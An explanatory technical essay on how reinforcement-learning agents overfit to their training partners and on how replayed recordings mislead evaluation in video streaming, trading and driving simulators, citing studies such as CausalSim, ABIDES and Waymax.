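An obvious fix is to let the neighbor learn too. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) tested this in an experiment that has become the standard historical example. The researchers trained pairs of agents to play laser tag on a small grid, where an agent scores a point by hitting the other twice with a beam of light. Both agents learned throughout, each treating the other as part of the environment. The researchers repeated the training several times, changing only the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random choices. Then they paired player 1 from one run with player 2 from another.

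The resulting table of scores is called a *joint-policy correlation matrix*. Its diagonal holds the scores of pairs that trained together, and the other cells hold the scores of pairs that had not trained together. The mean return, counting both players' points, was 30.44 on the diagonal and 20.03 elsewhere, a loss of 34.2 percent. All the players trained on the same game, with the same algorithm and for the same amount of training.

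An agent can overfit to a partner even when that partner is also learning. Two agents that learn together can settle into habits that fit each other, after which each trains with a partner that has mostly stopped changing.

Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, give a tiny game that isolates the effect. Two players each choose one of three actions at the same moment and receive the same payoff:

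| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action 1** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Action 2** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Action 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A pair that trains together earns 2 by settling on either action 1 or action 2, and nothing in the game favors one over the other. When agents from different pairs meet, they match half the time and clash half the time, so they earn 0 on average. They would have earned 1 by always choosing action 3, but they had no reason to learn this in training because they earned 2 with their partners.

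Forkel and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. With a common training algorithm at a low setting for randomness, four-player teams that had trained together scored 24.59 out of a possible 25. Teams assembled from different training runs scored 0.31, presumably because a hint that means "play this card" to one player means something else to another.

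In *When Will You Hand It Over?*, Khoshnazar, Degany and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid robot to take a parcel from a partner that was also learning. In two training runs, the robot succeeded in 95 and 89.5 percent of handovers with that partner. With scripted partners it had not encountered before, it succeeded in 30.5 percent in both runs.

The researchers then changed one property of the partner at a time. Removing the partner's small corrections of position or tilt made almost no difference. When the robot's own partner started one second later, success fell from 95 to 6 percent in one run and from 87 to 33.5 percent in the other. The two agents shared a reward, and waiting reduced it, so the partner had always started at once. The robot had learned where the parcel would be at a certain moment. When the partner started late, the robot met the parcel 30 centimeters from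 the handover point instead of 9, with its hand already 42 percent closed, and formed a stable grasp only 13 percent of the time. As in the cutting-in example, the robot was in a situation it hadn't trained for.

Training scores don't reveal such habits. In *Territory Paint Wars* (2026), two agents that learned a competitive game by playing each other kept winning about half their games, while their win rate against an outside opponent fell to 21.6 percent. Similarly, *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) reports that two pricing algorithms, trained separately and then paired without further learning, can earn less than under ordinary competitive pricing.

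Some swaps cost nothing, however:

| Task | With training partner | With a stranger | Who the stranger is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small map (Lanctot and colleagues) | 30.44 | 20.03 | Partner from another run |
| Laser tag, larger map (Lanctot and colleagues) | 20.15 | 5.71 | Partner from another run |
| Gathering apples (Lanctot and colleagues) | 147.34 | 146.89 | Partner from another run |
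| Hanabi, two players (Forkel and colleagues) | 24.51 | 15.45 | Partner from another run |
| Hanabi, three players (Forkel and colleagues) | 24.76 | 3.57 | Partners from other runs |
| Handover, first run (Khoshnazar and colleagues) | 95% | 96% | Partner from the other run |
| Handover, first run (Khoshnazar and colleagues) | 95% | 30.5% | Scripted partner |

Lanctot and colleagues suggest that the apple gatherers lost almost nothing because their task doesn't require coordination. In laser tag, the loss grew with the size of the map, as the agents saw less of what was happening and presumably had to rely more on expectations.

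Policies from separate training runs can coordinate with each other if every run learns the same habits. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) trained driving policies by *self-play*, in which the surrounding cars are copies of the policy being trained. At one stage of training, cars reached their goal in 94.3 percent of cases, whether their neighbors came from the same run or a different one. The paper attributes this to the shared starting point, since every run began by imitating human drivers and was penalized for straying far from that behavior. Success fell when the surrounding cars replayed recordings, which the paper attributes to the policy attempting merges in which it counted on other cars to cooperate. In two-player Hanabi, Forkel and colleagues nearly closed the gap between scores with partners from the same run and from different runs (24.48 against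 24.45) by rewarding random choices more strongly during training, which discourages arbitrary habits. In another game, the same method closed the gap only at settings where the agents could no longer learn to play well.

The handover results also show that the choice of stranger matters. Partners from the other run had the same habit of starting at once, so the swap hardly exposed it. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) offers some reassurance about swapping seeds. It tested agents trained with 11 versions of one coordination method, which differed in code details that two independent teams might well choose differently. Strangers from the same version scored 4.89 on average, and strangers from different versions scored 4.85. But all these agents came from the same method and the same reward. A swap between runs detects habits that differ from run to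 run, but it will miss a habit that the reward produces every time, even though another company's controller may not share it.

### Can memory solve the problem?

One objection is that a policy with memory doesn't have to commit to one kind of neighbor, because it can watch its neighbor for a while, work out what kind it is, and respond accordingly. For example, it could cut in front of cars that have yielded before and wait behind the rest.

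Networks with memory can learn to adapt to different partners. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, trained agents to cook in a simulated kitchen with partners whose speeds at two jobs varied. The agents had a memory but no special component for modeling partners. They still learned to give each partner the job it did faster, even when the partner's speeds had not occurred in training. Agents with the same kind of memory did worse if they had trained with only one partner.

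Memory therefore helps only if the policy has a reason to use it. The handover robot had a memory and still learned to reach at a single moment. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) shows how little a policy may use its memory. Four agents earned reward by predicting one another's next actions. Agents with memory scored 9.97, but agents that received no observations still scored about 9, because all four had settled into predictable patterns. When the researchers replaced two of the four with agents that followed fixed rules, the score of the agents with memory fell to 4.80. The same kind of network did learn to use its memory when it trained from the start with two partners that repeated cycles of actions, beginning each episode at a random point in the cycle. Although these partners' rules never changed, the learner had to watch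 them to succeed.

Even a policy that uses its memory can recognize only what training has prepared it for. *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (2026) trains a classifier to estimate how many steps ahead an opponent reasons, then uses the best response to that level. The classifier must pick a level from its list, even if none fits the opponent. In the handover study, further training with random, hidden delays raised success with unfamiliar scripted partners to about 80 percent. But one type of partner withdrew permanently if the parcel moved more than 3 centimeters before it let go, and every version of the robot succeeded less than 5 percent of the time with that partner.

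The neighbor's behavior must also stay the same long enough for the policy to identify it. Suppose that drivers come in two equally common types, one that yields 99.5 percent of the time and one that yields 90 percent, and that cutting in is the right choice only with the first type. Each time a driver yields, the odds that it is the first type grow by a factor of 0.995/0.9, or about 1.11. An ideal observer needs to see 19 yields and no refusals before cutting in has the higher expected payoff. Two cars on a highway will almost never share that many merges. Two senders on a link affect each other far more often, so identification is more plausible there.

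Now suppose the observer has seen 100 yields, which puts the odds at about 23,000 to 1, and the owner then retunes the car to yield 90 percent of the time. Each refusal divides the odds by 20. If the observer assumes that drivers never change type, it will keep cutting in until the car has refused at least three times, and it loses 10 with each refusal. The longer the neighbor has been consistent, the more slowly such an observer notices a change. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* calls this problem *policy drift*. If the neighbor keeps updating its policy, its past actions don't come from a single policy that the learner could infer. The level-K classifier's basic training avoids this problem by keeping both players' policies fixed within each episode.

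If the neighbor learns, the ability to adapt can become a weakness. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. After training against many randomly drawn strategies, an agent could identify a new opponent and find a good response within a single game. They then froze this agent and trained a second one against it. The second agent learned to extort the first, using the way it adapted to steer it into cooperating on unfair terms.

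## What goes wrong when recorded traces stand in for systems that respond?

In video streaming, researchers could measure how inaccurate replay is by comparing a replay simulator's forecasts with what happened to real viewers.

### The exogenous trace assumption

Replaying a trace is valid only if the recording would have been the same under a different controller. *CausalSim* (Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues, 2022) calls this the *exogenous trace assumption*.

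They describe the system with two equations:

m = F(a, u)

next state = G(o, m, a)

Here a is the controller's action and o is the current state of the part the builder simulates, such as a video player. The trace m records how the rest of the system behaved. The *hidden condition* u is whatever nobody logged, such as the capacity of the network link and the number of other senders on it.

A replay simulator takes m from the recording, where it resulted from the old controller's action, and puts it into G together with the new controller's action. This treats F(new action, u) as equal to F(old action, u), which amounts to deleting the arrow from a to m in a causal diagram. The forecast can then be wrong even if G is perfect.

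### How a video player changes its own recording

A streaming site cuts each video into chunks a few seconds long and stores each chunk at several quality levels. An *adaptive bitrate algorithm* chooses the level for each chunk. Chunks that have arrived wait in a buffer, and the video stalls when the buffer is empty. The algorithm's neighbors are the server's congestion controller and the other senders on the link, which together determine the throughput. Builders of streaming simulators usually leave these neighbors out and replay the throughput that earlier viewers received.

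But throughput depends on the size of the chunk. A congestion controller needs time to discover how much the link can carry, so a small chunk may arrive before the server has reached full speed. The usual simulator updates the buffer by the rule

b′ = max(0, b − s/c) + T,

where b is the number of seconds of video in the buffer, s the size of the next chunk, c the recorded throughput and T the playing time of a chunk.

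Suppose a player chose a chunk of 2 megabits, which arrived in one second, so the log shows 2 megabits per second. A chunk of 8 megabits would have given the server time to speed up and would have arrived in two seconds. The simulator divides 8 by the recorded 2 and gets four seconds. With three seconds of video in the buffer, it predicts a one-second stall, although the chunk would actually have arrived with a second to spare. The error goes the other way if the recording comes from an algorithm that prefers large chunks, because the simulator then predicts that small chunks will arrive sooner than they would.

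Researchers can measure such errors with data from Puffer, a public streaming site at Stanford that assigns viewers to algorithms at random. Alomar and colleagues used more than ten months of this data, from July 2020 to June 2021, covering more than 230,000 sessions on slow connections with five algorithms. Random assignment should make network conditions about the same in every group, but the distribution of recorded throughput clearly differed between viewers assigned to two of the algorithms, BBA and BOLA2. The throughput traces are therefore not exogenous.

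The researchers then set aside one algorithm's data, simulated that algorithm on the other groups' sessions, and compared the result with the data they had set aside. They did this for three algorithms. The main measure was the stall rate, the share of time viewers spend waiting.

| Simulator | Treatment of throughput | Error in predicted stall rate |
|---|---|---|
| Expert replay | Repeats the recording and applies the buffer rule | 49 to 68% |
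| Supervised learning | Repeats the recording and applies a neural network trained on the logs | 29 to 187% |
| CausalSim | Estimates what throughput the new choice would have produced | 2 to 28% |

The neural network was trained on millions of video chunks, but it took the recorded throughput as given, so it could not account for how an algorithm's choices affect throughput. When the researchers simulated BBA on the sessions of BOLA2 viewers, both replay methods predicted buffer levels closer to BOLA2's than to BBA's.

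CausalSim ranked two nearly equal algorithms in the wrong order. In about 30 percent of the pairings of old and new algorithms, the supervised network predicted buffer levels slightly better than CausalSim did. The two algorithms in those pairings made similar choices, and every simulator did well. As with replayed road traffic, recorded traces work well as long as the new controller behaves much like the old one.

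### Estimating the hidden condition

CausalSim uses random assignment to estimate how the choice of chunk affects throughput, an effect that replaying a recorded trace leaves out. In the simplest version, throughput is a factor for the chunk size multiplied by the hidden network condition. Suppose viewers are randomly assigned to two groups, one that always gets small chunks and averages 2 megabits per second, and another that always gets large chunks and averages 3. Because the assignment is random, the hidden conditions are the same on average in both groups, so the difference must come from the chunks. Large chunks therefore get 1.5 times the throughput of small ones, and a session that got 1 megabit per second with a small chunk would have gotten 1.5 with a large one.

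The full method replaces this ratio with three neural networks. The first estimates the hidden condition from the action and the throughput. The second predicts from that estimate which algorithm the viewer had. If its predictions are better than chance, the estimate still contains an effect of the algorithm, and training adjusts the first network to remove it. The third predicts the next state from the current state, the new action and the estimated condition.

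The method assumes that its data come from a randomized trial of sufficiently different algorithms, and that the controller's actions don't affect the hidden condition. Alomar and colleagues give internet routing as a case that violates the second assumption, because changing the route also changes the link and the traffic competing on it.

The assumption about hidden conditions also limits which neighbor reactions CausalSim can model. If a competing sender slows down while a large chunk is arriving, F can include that reaction. But if the sender then stays slow for the next ten seconds, the chunk has changed the conditions for later chunks, which CausalSim assumes can't happen. CausalSim also can't predict that the sender's owner will retune it next month. The paper recommends running a new randomized trial when conditions change.

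### A retuned algorithm that replay would have rejected

In the original trial, the BOLA1 algorithm stalled 82 percent more than BBA. Alomar and colleagues suspected that BOLA1's two parameters were poorly tuned. They used CausalSim to try more than 150 settings of the two algorithms in two days, picked a version of BOLA1 that looked better than BBA, and had Puffer deploy it to real viewers.

Expert replay predicted that the new version of BOLA1 would stall 1.34 times as much as BBA, while CausalSim predicted about 0.63 times as much. In deployment, the new version stalled 0.7 times as much as BBA. Expert replay also predicted that no setting of BOLA1 would stall less than BBA, so an engineer who trusted that prediction would have given up on an algorithm that turned out to be better.

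This is one deployment of one version, on slow connections, and the viewers and networks had changed since the original trial. The difference in stalling was still clear, but the estimates of picture quality were too uncertain to distinguish the two algorithms.

BOLA1 is a hand-written rule, but tuning its two parameters for the best score in a simulator is a small version of training. A learning algorithm would have received the same misleading scores, and a neural network, with thousands of parameters, has more ways to fit the simulator's errors.

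### Order books and price impact

Trading raises the same problem, except that the learned controller's actions can change the price itself.

Most exchanges match buyers and sellers through a *limit order book*. A limit order sets a price and stays in the book until someone accepts it. A market order trades immediately with the best orders in the book. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the best offer to buy is at $585.33 and the cheapest offers to sell are 200 shares at $585.94, 200 at $585.98 and 200 at $586.10. A market order to buy 500 shares uses up the first two sell offers and half of the third. The cheapest remaining sell offer is then at $586.10, so the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices rises by 8 cents, a change called *price impact*.

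*Market replay* feeds recorded orders into a simulated exchange at their original times and adds the learned controller's orders. *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* explains that recorded data can reproduce *direct* impact, which comes from using up waiting orders, but not *indirect* impact, which comes from other traders adjusting to the controller's actions. In the notation above, m is the other traders' later orders, and replay has no arrow from a to m.

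Without reactions from other traders, a simulated price based on historical data must return to the historical path after a trade, as Hafsi and Vittori (2024) point out in *Optimal Execution with Reinforcement Learning in a Multi-Agent Market Simulator*. In a real market, part of a trade's impact may fade slowly and part may be permanent, for example because other traders take a large purchase as a sign that the buyer knows something.

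Replayed market data is most misleading for programs that buy or sell a large amount in pieces. Suppose a trader wants 1,000 shares and every 100 shares bought push the price up by 4 cents. Buying everything at once raises the price by 40 cents, so the average share costs 20 cents more than the starting price. The trader could instead buy 100 shares at a time, pausing after each purchase. If the price fully recovers during each pause, as it does in replay when the pauses are long enough, the average extra cost is only 2 cents. If half of each increase remains, it is 11 cents. If all of it remains, the extra cost is 20 cents again, and splitting the order saves nothing. A policy trained in replay therefore learns to rely on a recovery that may not happen when real traders respond.

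### One large order in two simulated markets

Balch and colleagues compared replay with a market of interacting programs, using the simulator ABIDES for both. The replay used an hour of real orders for one stock. They inserted a single market order twice as large as the best waiting offer and compared the midpoint price over time with that in a run without the order. They repeated this for 100 purchases and 100 sales, each in its own run, and also tried orders from half to ten times the size of the best offer.

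The price jumped and then moved back toward its recorded path. It returned and stayed there after sales, but returned more slowly after purchases. Larger orders caused larger jumps that took longer to disappear.

The interactive market had 100 "zero intelligence" traders, programs that choose at random whether to buy or sell but set their prices using a noisy estimate of the stock's value. One extra trader placed a large order that took everything on offer within 1 percent of the best price. The simulation ran in 100 pairs, with the same random numbers in both runs of a pair and the large order in only one. This time, the price settled at a new level instead of returning to the old one.

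The price stayed at the new level partly because the background traders' valuations depend on how many shares they already own, and the large order had changed their holdings. The traders also sometimes accept the current price instead of waiting for a better one, so a changed price affects what they do next. This happened without any trader learning, since all of them were fixed-rule neighbors.

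The comparison is confounded because the two markets also differed in their order sizes, traders and clocks. The interactive market ran in abstract time units, each of which the researchers treated as a tenth of a second. The experiment also involved no learned policy. It shows that the choice of simulator can determine whether an order has a lasting effect, but it doesn't show how large that effect is in real markets.

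Balch and colleagues say it is unclear whether the interactive market is realistic. They find its lasting impact closer to existing theory, but decline to call either method better. Nobody can check directly, because a real market runs only once, so no one can observe what the price would have done without the order. *Get Real* (Vyetrenko, Byrd and colleagues, 2019) compared simulated markets with real ones on many statistics and found significant discrepancies. A more varied population of traders came closer to real markets than zero intelligence traders alone. Tuning such a population is difficult, partly because public data usually don't identify the trader behind each order.

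### When orders are small

Jerome, Palmer and Savani (2022) give a good defense of replay in *Market Making with Scaled Beta Policies*. They note that a replayed market is perfect by definition if the agent places no orders, and should be accurate if the agent's orders are too small to change what others do. They contrast this with interactive simulators, which respond to the agent but are of questionable realism. They add that this defense fails once the agent accounts for too large a share of trading. *LOB-Bench* (2025) mentions that enough time must also pass between trades.

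Recordings also contain informed trading, which is hard to invent. Lejmi (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books*, trained market makers on replayed orders from 417 markets on Polymarket, where people trade contracts on future events. Some of the recorded traders knew more than the market maker and traded with it just before the price moved against it. Lejmi argues that simulators with synthetic traders tend to understate the resulting losses. None of the trained market makers showed a reliable profit, so replay at least did not understate these losses. But these order books are thin, which makes it harder to assume that an order is too small to affect the market.

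How small is small enough? Studies of real trades find that impact grows roughly with the square root of order size. Abbade and Costa (2026), in *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments*, give the law as

I = Y · σ · √(Q/V),

where I is the relative change in price, σ the stock's daily volatility, Q the size of the whole order, V the daily trading volume and Y a constant between about 0.5 and 1. Take Y = 0.5 and a volatility of 2 percent. An order for 1 percent of the daily volume then moves the price by 0.1 percent, or 10 cents on a $100 stock. If the law still holds at a hundredth of that size, the smaller order moves the price by 1 cent, which is a tenth of the effect rather than a hundredth. A pension fund can ignore a cent per share, but a high-frequency trader may not earn much more than that.

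Nothing in training keeps orders small, either, if large ones cost nothing extra. Abbade and Costa trained agents to trade the stocks of the NASDAQ 100 index, once with a flat fee of 0.1 percent and once with price-impact costs that rise with order size. With the flat fee, one agent traded 19 percent of its portfolio per day and paid $200,000 in daily costs. When training included price impact, the same algorithm traded 1 percent per day and paid $8,000. This was the most extreme case, and careful tuning of the algorithms reduced excessive trading. Each agent was also tested with the cost model it had trained with, so the experiment shows how the assumption changes behavior but doesn't measure how much a flat-fee agent would lose in a market with impact. A builder who relies on the small-order argument should probably cap the order size in the simulator rather than expect the policy to keep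 orders small.

Ardaiz, Budati and Habibnia (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts for Cryptocurrency Order Execution*, trained policies to sell 20 units in a replayed bitcoin market, where the ten best price levels together typically held 20.9 units. Because the market was replayed, an order could take nearly the whole visible book without affecting later prices. Selling everything at once cost 0.21 basis points (hundredths of a percent), selling in equal portions cost 0.39, and every learned policy cost more than 0.39 on average.

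Ardaiz and colleagues attribute the low cost of selling at once partly to a rule in their simulator that gives late sales worse prices. But the simulator's order book does not react to sales, which favors gradual selling because each portion is priced as if the earlier sales had never happened. Since these distortions have opposite effects, the ranking is weak evidence of how the strategies would compare in a real market.

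### Learned simulators that react too strongly

A recording of a market can't react to a new trader, but it contains real traders' reactions to one another. A neural network might learn these reactions and apply them to the new trader. *LOB-Impact Benchmark* (Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five networks that generate a market's orders one message at a time, much as a language model generates text. It inserted 100 market orders of typical size into each simulated market, or about a tenth of all market orders in that period.

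To separate the traders' reactions from the orders' mechanical effect on the price, they ran each simulation again with the inserted orders hidden from the network. The orders still used up offers in the book, but the simulated traders could not respond to them. In all 25 combinations of network and stock, the price moved at least three times as far when the orders were visible to the network. The networks had learned to react, even though they were trained only to predict the next message in historical data.

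The networks reacted much too strongly to the inserted orders. For the chipmaker AMD, the impact was 4 to 17 times as large as in real markets. It also didn't fade as it does in real markets, where the price usually gives back about a third of the impact within one or two times the order's duration after an order of this kind ends, and about half within ten times. In four of the five simulated AMD markets, the price was still above its peak at the end of the test. It fell in the fifth, but that network's prices drifted downward even without the inserted orders. No network produced a credible recovery on any of the five stocks.

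Nigmatulin and colleagues suspect that the networks' memory is too short. The networks had 500 or 4,000 messages of context, while the inserted AMD order spanned about 40,000, so they may have lost track of what the price was before the order began. The researchers have not yet tested this with longer memories. For now, they consider such networks unsuitable for teaching programs to execute large orders. In the example with 1,000 shares, a policy trained in one of these markets would learn that pausing between purchases gains nothing, the opposite of what it would learn from replay.

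Ordinary realism checks don't detect either error. The plain recording necessarily passed the benchmark's check of normal market behavior perfectly, but it showed no impact. Networks that matched historical statistics more closely did not reliably show more realistic impact.

### Trained policies in markets that respond

The most direct test would be to train one policy in a replay of recorded market data and another in a responsive market, then run both in the responsive market. Recent work comes close to this test.

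*Robust Reinforcement Learning in Finance* (2025) gave portfolio-management policies trained at low trading volume much more money to trade, and compared their final portfolio values with and without price impact. At low volume, an ordinary policy did almost as well as one trained to withstand a range of possible impacts. As volume grew, the ordinary policy's performance deteriorated rapidly and it had larger temporary losses. These results support the small-order argument and show where it stops working, although the price impact came from a model rather than from real traders.

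In *JaxMARL-HFT*, Mohl, Li and colleagues (2025) added two learning agents to a year of replayed orders for Amazon stock. The first had to buy or sell a fixed amount, and the second was a market maker. They then tested each agent against both the learned version of the other and a standard fixed rule. The first agent got worse prices against the learned market maker than against the fixed rule.

Unlike the agents in the laser tag and Hanabi partner swaps, this agent did worse against the opponent it had trained with. The learned market maker was presumably harder to trade with, and a test against the fixed rule alone would have overstated the agent's performance. The rest of the market was still a recording that did not respond to either agent.

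Other researchers use simulated traders instead of recordings. *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained market makers in the ABIDES simulator against zero, one, five or seven competitors, then tested them as market conditions changed. Hafsi and Vittori also used ABIDES, where their agent learned to execute a large order at a lower cost than standard schedules. But they trained and tested it among the same kinds of simulated traders, so some of its advantage may depend on behavior that real traders don't share.

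## What do driving simulators show about replayed and reactive traffic?

Researchers have trained driving policies in one kind of simulated traffic and tested them in another. The two usual kinds are replayed cars and cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that brakes each car to keep its distance from the one ahead.

### A rule for following the car ahead

A replayed car can drive straight through the learner's car, which the simulator counts as a collision.

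An IDM car can brake. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published the model in 2000, and it computes a car's acceleration from its speed v, the gap s to the car ahead, and the speed Δv at which the gap is closing:

acceleration = a · [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²]

s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Here v₀ is the driver's desired speed, a is the maximum acceleration, b is a comfortable braking rate, s₀ is the smallest acceptable gap, and T is the desired time gap to the car ahead. s\* is the gap the driver wants at that moment. The car brakes when the actual gap is well below s\*.

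Suppose v₀ is 30 meters per second, T is 1.5 seconds, s₀ is 2 meters, and a and b are both 1.5 meters per second squared. A car is driving at 15 meters per second when the learner cuts in 20 meters ahead of it at 12 meters per second. The desired gap is then 2 + 22.5 + 15 = 39.5 meters, and the formula gives a braking rate of 4.4 meters per second squared, which is hard but possible. A replayed car wouldn't brake in response, and would hit the learner in under seven seconds unless the learner sped up or the recorded car slowed down anyway.

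If the learner merges and leaves only 10 meters, the formula gives a deceleration of 22 meters per second squared, more than twice what an ordinary car can manage. Unless the simulator caps the braking, IDM cars will brake hard enough to prevent crashes that no real driver could have prevented.

### Four combinations of training and test traffic

In *Waymax* (2023), Fu, Gulino and colleagues ran what is now the standard historical experiment. Waymax is a driving simulator built on scenes that Waymo recorded on real streets. Each scene lasts nine seconds, and the first second sets the starting positions. The simulator's IDM cars stay on their recorded paths and use the formula only to choose their speed, so they can brake for the learner but can't swerve around it.

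The researchers trained policies with a reinforcement learning method that estimates the future reward of each action. The car received a penalty of 1 for each step in a collision and another for each step off the road, and no other reward. They trained one group of policies among replayed cars and another among IDM cars, with three training runs each, and tested both groups in both kinds of traffic.

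| Training traffic | Test traffic | Scenes with a collision | Distance driven, compared with the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Replay | 8.67% | 194% |
| Replay | IDM | 4.91% | 215% |
| IDM | Replay | 25.15% | 163% |
| IDM | IDM | 6.50% | 178% |

Changing the test traffic from replay to IDM lowered the collision rate for both groups. Some of the collisions in replay are artifacts, because the recorded driver would have braked on seeing the learner. The collision measure also counts collisions regardless of fault, including those where a replayed car hits the learner from behind. Fu and colleagues describe reactive test cars as a way to reduce unrealistic collisions.

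Artifacts can't explain most of the 25.15 percent, however. Policies trained in replay collided in 8.67 percent of scenes in the same test, so about two thirds of the IDM-trained policies' collisions were avoidable, even among cars that never brake. Fu and colleagues believe that the IDM-trained policies had exploited neighbors that stop for them, so they had less need to learn to avoid collisions themselves. The result matches the earlier cutting-in example, but it comes from simulated scenes that start from real recordings.

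The true collision rate of these policies is unknown. If real drivers brake more than recorded cars and less reliably than IDM cars, the rate is between 6.50 and 25.15 percent, which is too wide a range to help much in deciding whether to put the car on a road.

The more surprising result is that, when tested among IDM cars, the replay group had fewer collisions than the group trained with IDM cars, 4.91 percent against 6.50. Training searches for a best response to the traffic it uses, so a policy trained among IDM cars should do at least as well there as one trained elsewhere. The search evidently fell short of the best response. One plausible reason is that the policies learned only from penalties, and IDM cars prevent many of the collisions a policy could learn from. However, the gap is only 1.6 percentage points over three training runs, so it deserves less confidence than the 16.5-point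 gap in the replay test.

Recorded traffic is least reliable around a car that strays far from the human's recorded path, and nothing in the reward encouraged these cars to stay near it, either. They drove about twice as far as the human. In the IDM test, they were on average about 10 meters from where the human had been at the same moment, compared with 2.3 meters for the best policy trained by imitation.

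### The best case for replay

Canevaro and colleagues built DriveMLP so that the learner has a strong reason to stay near the recording. Their reward compares the car with the human who drove the recorded route:

position score = exp(−d / 3k)

speed score = exp(−|difference in speed| / 4)

reward = 0.7 × position score + 0.3 × speed score

Here d is the distance between the car and the human's position at the same moment, and k is how far the human moved in the last step. Dividing by k allows larger errors at higher speeds. If the human moved 10 meters, a car that is 5 meters off and 2 meters per second too fast gets scores of 0.85 and 0.61, and a reward of 0.77. The reward does not include traffic rules.

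Rewarding the learner for following the human's recorded path works only with replayed traffic. If the learner hesitates and a reactive neighbor takes the gap that the human had used, the learner would be rewarded for driving into that neighbor. With replayed cars, the human's path is always clear because the human drove it among those same cars. Canevaro and colleagues therefore treat non-reactive traffic as a design principle, whereas most simulator builders treat it as a compromise.

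The comparison with the human still becomes meaningless if the learner is in a very different situation. An episode ends with a penalty of 1 if the car leaves the drivable area, overlaps another object or deviates too far from the human. The deviation rule is based on speed, not distance, and applies when the human is moving faster than 1 meter per second and the car is going more than twice as fast as the human. A car that falls behind never triggers this rule, so only the lower reward encourages it to catch up.

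DriveMLP was tested on Val14, a standard set of scenes from the nuPlan benchmark, once with replayed traffic and once with IDM traffic. Scores run from 0 to 100 and combine measures such as collisions, progress and comfort.

| Planner | Replayed traffic | IDM traffic | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | 84.27 | 76.95 | 7.32 |
| PLUTO (without refinement) | 88.89 | 78.11 | 10.78 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.87 | 82.80 | 7.07 |
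| Flow Planner | 90.43 | 83.31 | 7.12 |
| DriveMLP | 90.38 | 86.51 | 3.87 |

DriveMLP scored about the same as Flow Planner in replay and 3.2 points higher in reactive traffic, although it had never trained with reactive cars. On another set of scenes, Test14, it scored slightly higher in IDM traffic than in replay (87.06 against 86.38). So a policy trained only on replay does not necessarily fail when other cars react to it.

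The other planners in the table also learned from recordings, but by *open-loop imitation*, in which a network is trained to copy what the human did in each recorded situation and never encounters the results of its own mistakes. DriveMLP drove in the simulator during training. When Canevaro and colleagues trained DriveMLP's network by open-loop imitation instead, it scored 53.64 in replay and 32.36 in IDM traffic, so the training method made a large difference. Because the table compares ways to learn from recordings, it can't show whether DriveMLP would have done better with reactive neighbors, and DriveMLP's reward rules out training it with them to find out.

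Canevaro and colleagues offer a hypothesis for why DriveMLP lost less than the others. Open-loop imitators may learn links between other cars' positions and the human's actions, and these links break when the other cars start to react. A policy trained on the consequences of its own steering and braking may rely more on its own car's motion. In support, they report that information about the car's own speed and steering raised DriveMLP's replay score from 78.79 to 90.38 but lowered the scores of open-loop imitators. This result fits the hypothesis but doesn't test the part about neighbors, because all the traffic in this comparison was replayed.

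DriveMLP's remaining losses are concentrated in scenes where neighbors matter. Its score near multiple vehicles fell from 95.01 in replay to 83.69 in IDM traffic, and its score when starting a left turn fell from 88.55 to 74.08. Its score for stopping behind another car rose a little. Its failures include side collisions and missed chances to cross an intersection while the way was briefly clear. On InterPlan, which adds rare and difficult interactions to nuPlan scenes, it scored 37.07 on the official set, compared with PLUTO's 49.27.

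In the reactive test, Canevaro and colleagues also replayed the human driver's recorded path among IDM cars. It scored 82.02, lower than three of the five planners. The human had responded to the real cars, and the IDM cars were in different positions. A score in IDM traffic partly measures how well a planner interacts with IDM cars, so DriveMLP's score of 86.51 does not prove that it drives better than people.

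### Adding reactive cars to training

Two more recent projects compared replayed with reactive neighbors in training while keeping most other things the same.

In *SIMSCALE*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2025) trained camera-based planners on real data plus artificial scenes. To make the artificial scenes, they took recorded ones, moved the car off its recorded path, computed how the surrounding cars would move, and rendered what the cameras would have seen. For one type of planner, with a smaller and a larger image network, they generated the scenes once with replayed neighbors and once with IDM neighbors.

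| Training data | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Real scenes only | 38.3 | 41.9 |
| Plus 141,000 scenes with replayed neighbors | 43.7 | 45.6 |
| Plus 120,000 scenes with IDM neighbors | 44.4 | 46.7 |

The artificial scenes with replayed neighbors added 5.4 and 3.7 points. Reactive neighbors added a further 0.7 and 1.1 points, even with fewer scenes. Most of the benefit came from showing the planner situations in which its car was out of place, whether or not the neighbors reacted. The test traffic was also reactive, so the planner trained with IDM neighbors may have had an advantage from training in similar traffic.

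*Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, from March 2026, appears to favor training on a mixture of replayed and reactive traffic. It trained a model to predict and execute a car's path over six seconds. The surrounding cars in training were replayed, simulated by a neural network, or half of each. All tests used replayed traffic. The table gives the percentage of test runs with a collision, by how often the model made a new plan.

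| Time between plans | Trained with replayed cars | Trained with simulated cars | Trained with half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 2.96 | 2.89 | 2.90 |
| 2 seconds | 2.38 | 2.24 | 2.18 |
| 1 second | 2.24 | 2.10 | 2.00 |
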